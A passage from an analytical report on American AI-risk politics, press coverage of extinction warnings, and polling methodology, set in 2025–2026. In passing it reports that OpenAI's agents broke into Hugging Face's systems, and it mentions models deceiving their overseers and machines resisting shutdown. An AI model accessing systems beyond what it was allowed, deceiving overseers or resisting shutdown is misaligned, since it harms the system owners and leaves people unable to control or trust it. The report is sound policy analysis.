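Marsha Blackburn, whose constituents include Nashville's songwriters, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exceptions, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision. She said states had to be free to protect children and artists until Congress did. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

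The opposition was less complete than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, as did other senators who had been willing to pass it days earlier. The vote was also not about extinction. Republican governors objected in defense of their states' powers, and attorneys general from both parties objected on behalf of consumers. One argument resembled the extinction warnings. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill and then regretted it, said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Still, the vote showed that invoking China was not enough to make Republicans give up their states' laws.

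Trump tried again on his own on December 11, 2025, with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He began with the claim that leadership in AI would promote American security and "dominance across many domains". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and again threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare state rules on child safety.

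A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the states could keep regulating AI until a court or Congress stopped them. Later that month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models.

### Mythos and the canceled ceremony

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that frightened the administration. It was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company released it only to selected organizations. Global News reported that officials in the United States, Britain and Canada met bankers to discuss the threat, because banks run on old software that such a model could attack.

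On April 17 Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic was then in court fighting the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and work out which parts were nonsense. The Treasury wanted access to Mythos. One official complained that Anthropic was using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and another said every department except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models.

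Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the change remarkable because the administration had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a May podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), discussed reports that the White House might vet models before public release. Dean Ball had advised Trump's science office on AI.

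On May 20 the White House invited company heads to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. Officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly warned that the order's voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that. Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked days earlier for mandatory testing, a much stronger measure.

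Trump signed the order after all on June 2. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. Developers can ask the government whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using classified tests of hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also rules out any mandatory license or permit. Since the tests measure only hacking, a model that was bad at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers would not be covered.

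The White House seems to have gone well beyond its own order. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a post on LessWrong, had already reported that officials ordered Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos. In June, thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected officials to decide case by case which powerful models came out, when and for whom. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that companies had withheld models and released them again without outsiders knowing what had made them dangerous or safe. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, objected to secret standards and discretionary power.

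These are critics' accounts, and the government has published too little to check them fully. But the broad picture is believable because it comes from libertarians, conservatives and people who worry about AI catastrophe, who do not usually share a complaint about this administration. In December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Democratic bill to license advanced models would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Sacks had wanted to prevent a licensing system, but the country got something like one, without published rules or a right of appeal.

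### September 2026

After Coxon's resignation made extinction a national story, reporters asked Trump on September 10 about concerns that AI could end humanity. "No, I don't have any," he said. According to Constantin, Trump also said the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win on AI, and that it was about a year ahead of China, a lead that was "considered a lot".

That week Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense conference in Washington that the warnings amounted to fear of data centers and of change, expressed in well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that he cautioned against a "doom loop" of predictions about lost jobs and the end of humanity. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. Michael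 was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic's staff, because he was closely involved in the Pentagon's dispute with the company. He said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. As with the companies, his motive does not make him wrong, but he did not address the reasons Coxon's colleagues had given.

On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His officials disagreed about regulation. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), summarizing a report in *The Atlantic*, described Wiles and Bessent as open to it, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere.

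Later that month a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it, and Axios obtained a copy. The adviser blamed the movement for having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of preferring foreigners to citizens, shrimp to families (some effective altruists work on animal welfare) and possible machine minds to Americans. The adviser described Amodei as one of the movement's founders and, under the label "the Anthropic knot", listed his ties to it, including his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy. A source close to the administration told Axios that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach" at odds with America First. Trump's allies now associated Amodei with *doomerism*, their word for the outlook of people who warn of AI catastrophe.

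Anthropic had been denying a connection to effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei said of it in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, said it was "not a theme" of the company, and Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. Axios used these statements, which predated the memo, to give Anthropic's side of the story.

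The denials are slightly oversimplified, given the marriage to Karnofsky and Moskovitz's early investment. But the memo is less accurate about where the warnings came from. Turing and Good gave theirs before anyone called themselves an effective altruist, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis had just endorsed slowing down without belonging to Amodei's circle. Listing a movement's odder beliefs also doesn't show whether a company can control its models. The memo was still politically useful, because Republicans who might have listened to a warning about AI could now hear it as a message from their political opponents.

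### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed a one-page agreement on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

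Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". He could point to a vague reference in the text to future laws or regulations. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed the same day, directed the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The people issuing warnings reserve the word for something nobody has built, but Trump also uses it for existing AI, such as chatbots on government websites.

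On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (SI Force), led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Two of the three vice chairs are Michael and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm.

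At its first meeting, the SI Force commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the SI Force also assigned Michael to set up a way to report incidents. Michael had been warning of doom loops a month earlier.

The accord contained no dates, but the SI Force agreed on some with the six companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

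| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

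The White House said the controls are supposed to monitor the models' alignment and make sure they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The president still called AI taking over the world a hoax, but his task force was asking companies to watch for a small-scale loss of control.

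The SI Force could only make requests, because it is a group of officials, not an agency that Congress created with powers to inspect or fine. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and they could meet the first deadline by signing a contract as late as December 31. Three years earlier, seven companies had promised Biden outside testing on much the same terms.

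A company that ignored the SI Force would still be taking a risk. The administration buys AI on a huge scale, has tried to cut Anthropic off from military work, and seems to have held up releases without a law that clearly allowed it to. But such penalties depend on whether officials are angry with a company, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was unrelated to the safety tests in the accord.

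### How long the lead is, and what rules would cost it

Trump's estimate of a year is longer than others from his own side. In June 2025 Sacks said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. A month earlier, Altman had told Cruz's committee that American models were the best but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". None of the three published a method, and they may have been measuring different things, because China was further behind in chips than in models. The gap may also have widened after Sacks and Altman spoke.

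The length of America's lead matters a great deal for the argument. Trump cited the lead as a reason not to sign the May order, but a longer lead weakens that reason, because a country that is a year ahead can be more cautious without falling behind than one that is three months ahead.

If the 30-day review in the June order delayed every American model by a full month, a 12-month lead would shrink to 11 months and stay there. The delays would not accumulate, because companies would keep building while officials tested. The same review would use up a third of a three-month lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed a 90-day window, which would use up all of it. They accepted that this was a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and worried that the federal testing center might not have enough staff, since companies had recently released six models in three months. A backlog could turn a fixed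 delay into a growing one. They still thought the delay was worth it, and argued that a government with no settled process would overreact in the next emergency.

Slowing the research itself, as Amodei proposed, would give up more of America's lead. If American companies worked at half speed while China kept its pace, a 12-month lead would disappear in two years. The Americans would have done one year's worth of building in that time, which would give them one extra year to study their systems. A gentler slowdown could last longer but would yield the same extra year. By slowing down alone, America can gain only as much time as its lead, so Amodei's hope of an extra year or two would be optimistic unless China slowed down as well.

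This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Sacks himself said in January 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too.

China might also agree to some limits. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was an easy promise because neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and checking a limit on AI research would be far harder. Still, the administration has treated the prediction that China would never accept any restraint as a fact.

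With Mythos, an American company reached that level of hacking ability first and chose to give defenders a head start, which is a good argument for staying ahead. An article in Just Security drew the opposite lesson. It argued that Washington's focus on winning had left it without democratic control over its own companies, and asked what would happen if the next such model came from a lab that released it to everyone, as DeepSeek does. No law required Anthropic to be careful with Mythos in April, so the benefit of being first depended on the company's own choice.

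The race argument is weakest as a response to the extinction warning, because beating China protects Americans from Chinese AI but not from an American system that its makers cannot control. Mark Beall made this point to the House committee on China in 2025. Winning the race is the safer choice only if the chance of losing control is very small or the danger from China is nearly as bad as extinction. Trump has taken the position that the chance of losing control is very small. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that he was less sure.

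Anyone who puts a lead over China ahead of safety rules ought to put it ahead of chip sales too. On December 8, 2025, three days before he signed the order against state AI laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but far better than anything the company had been allowed to sell in China. Sacks has defended chip exports by arguing that they keep foreign developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. That could be right, but Chinese developers would still be using the chips to train their models in the meantime. Other chips reached China without permission. In December 2026 members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had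 not known, according to Hashim and colleagues.

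## How the press reported the warnings

The prediction that Peter Doocy read out at the White House in March 2023 came from an article Eliezer Yudkowsky had written for *Time*. Yudkowsky argued in full that AI would cause human extinction, in a magazine millions of Americans know, and news sites then wrote about him. Much of the dispute that followed was about one sentence on airstrikes.

### The airstrike sentence

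Yudkowsky was responding to the pause letter, which he had refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that nobody knew how to make a superhumanly smart AI care about people, and that if the first attempt failed, nobody would survive to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement gathered enough chips for such a run, the countries inside it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

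Business Insider led with Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to "shut it all down" and his two decades of warnings. Futurism, a technology news site, opened with his call to end AI "militantly". It quoted in full his sentence about destroying rogue data centers by airstrike, but added that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary", which he had not written. He had proposed a treaty that governments would enforce. Futurism also mocked him for "posturing" about children, but ended by saying that his view might be worth hearing.

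In notes he added on March 30 and 31, Yudkowsky complained that people were quoting a call for law and treaty as a call for violence, and that some thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He had not proposed nuclear strikes, but he had written that countries with nuclear weapons should accept *some risk* of a nuclear exchange, meaning that they should bomb the data center even if its owner threatened to retaliate. He had also written that preventing extinction by AI should come before preventing a full nuclear exchange, so a hurried reader could easily have misunderstood him. Reporters were right to mention the airstrike, because it was the most concrete and unusual thing he asked for, but a reader who saw only that sentence would not have learned why he thought it necessary.

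### Two columnists and four news stories, spring 2023

Newspaper columnists had already taken sides. On March 12 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* published "This Changes Everything", a column sympathetic to the warnings. He cited 10%, the higher of the two figures from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, and asked whether his readers would work on a technology with those odds. He wanted society either to adapt much faster or to make an enforceable decision to slow AI down.

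Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, took the opposite view later that month. He wrote that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy".

The one-sentence statement of May 30 was a bigger news story than either column. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, judges it the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for the danger. Three national news organizations led with the claim and the people making it:

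- Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote in the *New York Times* that industry leaders thought the technology they were building might threaten humanity's existence.
- The Associated Press story, which ran on local news sites as News12 New York's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), began with scientists and technology executives warning of "perils" to humankind.
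- For ABC News, Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, described hundreds of business leaders and public figures sounding "a sobering alarm".

The fourth story, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), opened the same way but gave much more space to motives. It reported that the writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. The center had not answered a question about its funding. The story ended with Merchant's line about marketing. Its web address contains the words "is it a marketing ploy", which may have been part of an earlier headline.

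Readers learned little from either approach about whether the warning was right. Roose came closest to addressing this, noting that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how" AI would cause such large disruptions and giving a short paragraph to skeptics who thought the technology too immature. Most of his article covered who had signed and what they had said before. This is a normal way to report a 22-word statement that contained no argument to examine and was news because of who signed it.

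### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The press was often more interested in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares than in the argument of the book they published in September 2025, even though reviewers had time to read it. Roose wrote a profile for the *New York Times* under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". Stephen Marche, who reviewed the book in the same newspaper, compared following its digressions to being stuck in a room with annoying college students trying mushrooms for the first time.

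Adam Becker, a science writer, argued in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had no scientific case for their certainty. His title, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", added the familiar charge about motives. He considered the two men sincere but said their talk of godlike machines helped the companies they opposed. At Vox, Sigal Samuel took the argument more seriously but was not persuaded. She compared it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, and concluded that each side interpreted the same facts through its own worldview.

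Becker's demand for evidence is reasonable because the book claims near certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares have no example of a superintelligence killing anyone, so they rely on analogies and an invented story about how it might happen. The same demand would be less reasonable if made of someone who puts the risk at 10%, because people can take precautions against a danger before they can demonstrate it. Samuel's approach is more useful to readers because they learn what they would have to believe to agree with either side.

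### Panic and inaction, September 2026

By the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, the warnings had become a political story. On September 9 the progressive site Common Dreams published *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), with a headline about "Congressional Inaction". Two days later Axios ran Solender's article under the headline "Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings".

Solender's article on Congress supports the first headline better than its own. Dozens of members had called for urgent action, but Congress has 535 members, and he reported that its leaders showed "little apparent urgency". He briefly quoted Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks on the danger, then turned to what politicians wanted to do about it. The only person in the article who assessed Coxon's claim was the anonymous Democrat who thought it was wrong.

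Opinion writers were also reluctant to settle the question. In *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, Talking Points Memo founder Josh Marshall discussed a new Politico poll about extinction. He warned readers not to treat majority opinion on the subject as a good guide to reality. He thought the poll mainly showed how deeply Americans disliked AI.

### "Terrified"

Two days after that poll came out, Futurism reported it under the headline "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI" (Landymore, 2026). The pollster, Public First, had asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, not whether they were terrified. The answers included "moderate", "significant" and "almost certain".

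That question asks for an estimate of risk, but the headline describes an emotion. Many people would call the risk of a house fire or a nuclear war moderate without feeling terrified. The 63% majority also includes the 26% who chose "moderate". Only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers, so even if all of them were terrified, they would not be a majority. The word "Now" also implies a change, which a single poll cannot show.

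Landymore's article was more accurate than its headline. He correctly reported that the majority saw at least a "moderate" chance, though he rounded 63% up to about two-thirds. But he wrote that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", partly because only 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. Respondents could believe the leaders were sincere and still think they were wrong.

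The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a news agency report in a Pakistani newspaper, had a better headline, which stayed close to the poll's question. The same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed up a different poll by saying that Americans wanted to slow AI development "but not stop it". At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did report on a feeling, and its headline used the milder word "concerned".

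### What researchers found when they counted

A dozen articles are too few to show what American coverage was like as a whole. That requires counting how often the news mentions extinction from AI, which few researchers have done.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarizes two older studies of AI coverage in general. One found that AI stories in five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 were mostly about business and technology. The other found that thirty years of *New York Times* coverage was optimistic overall, although worry about losing control of AI grew in the later years.

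*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) contains the most useful count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the 16,312 that reported some harm or risk and summarized each one. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

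The existential category covered human extinction, loss of control, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. It appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harms. That comes to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all those collected. North American outlets were slightly below the worldwide figure:

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of North American articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
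| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, harm to mental health | 14.1% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 7.6% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 6.7% |

An article could count in more than one row. Worldwide, outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than outlets on the left (9.1% versus 6.8%). This is a little surprising, since Republican politicians later dismissed the subject more than Democrats did.

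The same three researchers examined American outlets separately in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), using 7,893 articles from 69 outlets over the same period. GPT-4o again sorted the articles, but into different categories. The category closest to extinction, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. It also includes ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so the figure doesn't measure how many articles discussed extinction. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about ordinary failures, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities, including the possibility of AI annihilating humankind.

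These figures are rough. In the worldwide study, GPT-4o often categorized harms differently from the human coders, and the researchers judged about 15% of its choices in the test sample to be plainly wrong. They could not read most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. An average over 34 months hides short bursts of attention like the one after May 30, 2023, and a front-page story counts the same as a passing mention. Both samples end well before the 2025 book and the events of 2026. Still, even if the true share were three times as high, extinction would appear in only about a fifth of the North American articles that reported harms.

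### Opposite complaints about the coverage

Some critics think the press amplified unproven claims. According to Nieman Lab, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", has documented journalism that diverts attention from present harms by emphasizing possible extinction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* adds that reporters rarely mentioned the billionaires who had funded much of the movement behind the warnings. Politico's October 2023 investigation of the congressional fellows was an exception.

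Others complain that the press treated a grave claim as entertainment. When the White House exchange appeared online, one reader of Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, said the exchange was like something from *Don't Look Up*. In that 2021 film, television hosts banter with two astronomers trying to tell them that a comet is about to destroy the Earth.

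The first complaint describes some individual stories well. On May 30, 2023, three large news organizations put "extinction" in their headlines because of who had signed a one-sentence statement about it. The reports weren't false, since those people had signed it, but a reader could easily mistake the number of famous names for evidence. The complaint is wrong about the coverage overall, at least up to October 2024, because reporters wrote far more often about jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination than about extinction.

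There is less evidence for the second complaint, and nobody seems to have counted the jokes in the coverage. Marche's mushrooms, Marshall's joke title and the skull Futurism put above its poll story all fit the complaint, but the May 2023 news stories were sober.

Both problems may come partly from reporters' habit of building stories around what companies and their leaders do. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of AI articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. If American reporters work similarly, a chief executive's warning is news for the same reason a product launch is, and they can cover either without checking whether the claims are true. *Time* did print the case for expecting extinction at length in 2023, but as an opinion article by one of its proponents.

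## How many Americans fear extinction from AI, and how the question changes the answer

The Politico poll behind Futurism's "terrified" headline was one of at least five national polls between October 2025 and September 2026 that asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity or turn on people. The results varied widely. The lowest figure comes from a poll by the online magazine The Argument. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters in that poll thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. (The 25% in the headline leaves out the few who also named AI as one of their top two issues.) In Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 53% of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The highest figure, 73%, comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 30, 2026, which asked about concern for human survival.

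| Interviews | Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 23–27, 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% likely (20% very, 34% somewhat) |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | The Argument, reported by Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
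| September 13–15, 2026 | Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Published September 18, 2026 | CBS News | Adults | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

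Yahoo/YouGov's two parts add up to 54 because of rounding. The CBS question is much broader than the others. An AI system could harm people by crashing a car or shutting down a hospital, so the answers are weak evidence of how many Americans fear extinction.

### Why chance cannot explain the gap

Any poll can miss the true figure because a different sample of people would have given slightly different answers. If a pollster draws *n* people completely at random and a share *p* of them gives some answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. For 27% of 3,008 people, the margin is about 1.6 points either way.

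Real polls are less precise than this, mainly because of weighting. If too few young men reply, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, so the result depends more on a few people's answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.48 points for its 1,320 adults, while a purely random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.7. The poll's *design effect* is 1.67, which means that weighting made the variance of its estimates 1.67 times as large. If The Argument's poll had the same design effect, its margin would be about 2 points instead of 1.6.

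Yahoo/YouGov reports a margin of error of 3.1 points. Its 53% is 26 points higher than The Argument's 27%. Sampling error is far too small to explain that gap, which is roughly seven times the margin of error for the difference between the two polls.

The formula accounts only for chance, though, not for a misleading question or an unrepresentative sample. In the notes to a July survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) cautions that any poll may have "unmeasured factors".

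### Being concerned and thinking it likely

People can be very concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, just as a parent can be very concerned that a stranger will kidnap their child. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and said only that future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster could honestly tell Quinnipiac that this concerns them a lot, but should tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

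YouGov also asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 46% were concerned, including 19% who were very concerned. YouGov's wording was slightly stronger than Quinnipiac's, with "will" instead of "could potentially", but people were still rating their concern about a possibility.

Asking about concern rather than likelihood explains some of the gap between 27% and 73%, but not the gap between 27% and 53%, because The Argument and Yahoo/YouGov both asked what was likely. Some of the second gap may come from the answer options, since Yahoo/YouGov's results for this question have no "not sure" category. On the question just before it, about AI's effect on humanity, 13% said they were not sure. If the same share had answered "not sure" to the extinction question, and their views were otherwise typical,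 the 53% would have fallen to about 46%. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct", and some people might use it to mean that AI is ruining jobs, art or friendship.

A condition in the question can change what the answer means. Shortly before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, it had the firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that half of them said significant harm to humanity was very likely if AI was "developed without proper safeguards". Someone who is sure that companies will adopt proper safeguards could agree and still expect no harm, so the result supports the case for safeguards but doesn't show how many people expect harm.

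The time frame also matters. Hubinger and Hinton gave probabilities for the next ten years, while Yahoo/YouGov asked about "some point in the future" and Politico's pollster asked about what would happen "eventually". Both polls count a respondent who expects trouble in 2400 the same as one who expects it in 2030, so a majority in either poll does not mean that most respondents share Hubinger's or Hinton's estimate.

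### Four headlines from one set of answers

The total from Politico's poll depends heavily on which answers are added together. The 63% in the table includes 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20% who saw a significant risk. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. Sputnik is not a reliable source on American politics, but its other figures match those in The Express Tribune, and it had little reason to invent these two.

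Editors could truthfully have put 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% in a headline, depending on which answers they counted. Most chose 63%. Futurism and Common Dreams both added an emotion to the figure, the latter in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

None of the answers included a probability, so two people who both agreed with Hinton's 10% could choose different ones. One might call 10% a significant risk and the other a small one, because a 10% chance is tiny for rain and enormous for a plane crash. The headline figure would then count only one of them.

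### Who answered, and in which week

The Argument polled registered voters and the others polled adults, but this can't by itself account for the gap. Even if a third of adults were unregistered and all of them thought AI will probably destroy humanity, adding them to The Argument's voters would raise its 27% to only 51%, still short of Yahoo/YouGov's figure. The real difference between voters and other adults must be far smaller.

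How pollsters find respondents matters more in principle. In a *probability sample*, they draw names or addresses at random from the whole population. An *opt-in panel* consists of volunteers. YouGov (2025) says it selects people from such a panel to represent adult citizens, then weights them by gender, age, race and other traits. Weighting can correct for too many graduates but not for a trait nobody measured, such as a taste for alarming news. Some people also click through online surveys without reading them, which tends to inflate the number who appear to hold unusual beliefs.

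Asking a probability sample and an opt-in panel the same extinction question in the same week would help show whether the type of sample affects the answers. Annenberg uses a probability sample but did not ask about extinction. The Associated Press and the research center NORC also used one in late September 2026, and asked about a fairly close subject. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 of the 2,140 adults surveyed said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That makes it unlikely that only people who volunteer for surveys worry about control, though people can want AI kept under control without expecting it to cause extinction.

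The news also changed between polls. The Argument finished its interviews on June 3, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Politico's pollster started on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, and Quinnipiac cited "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when it introduced its results. The headlines probably raised the September figures, but they cannot have raised Yahoo/YouGov's, which is eleven months older.

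To measure how many points each cause accounts for, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different wording. Yahoo/YouGov did that in the same October survey, but for a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House. Half the respondents first read a quotation from President Trump promising that the result would be beautiful. It made no real difference, as 59% of them disapproved, compared with 57% of those who had not read it. No pollster in the table did this for extinction, so the size of each effect is a guess. The wording and the choice of answers probably matter most, since the other differences either don't fit the arithmetic or, like the news, came too late to explain Yahoo/YouGov's result.

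### More worry about people than about machines

Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33% chose agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

At least 40% of Americans are concerned about human survival but did not pick autonomous agents as the greater worry. This minimum assumes that everyone who did pick them is among the 73% concerned about survival. Setting aside people with no opinion and those who expected no harm leaves at least 26% who are concerned about human survival and worry more about human misuse. They may be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus or a government with a drone army. Those are serious fears, and some are fears of extinction, but they differ from Coxon's fear that the companies will lose control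 of what they build.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. But the question made respondents pick one of two dangers even if both terrified them, so it shows which danger more people ranked first, not how much more it worried them. "Harm to humanity" can also mean fraud and deepfakes, which are much more familiar than a machine that resists being shut down.

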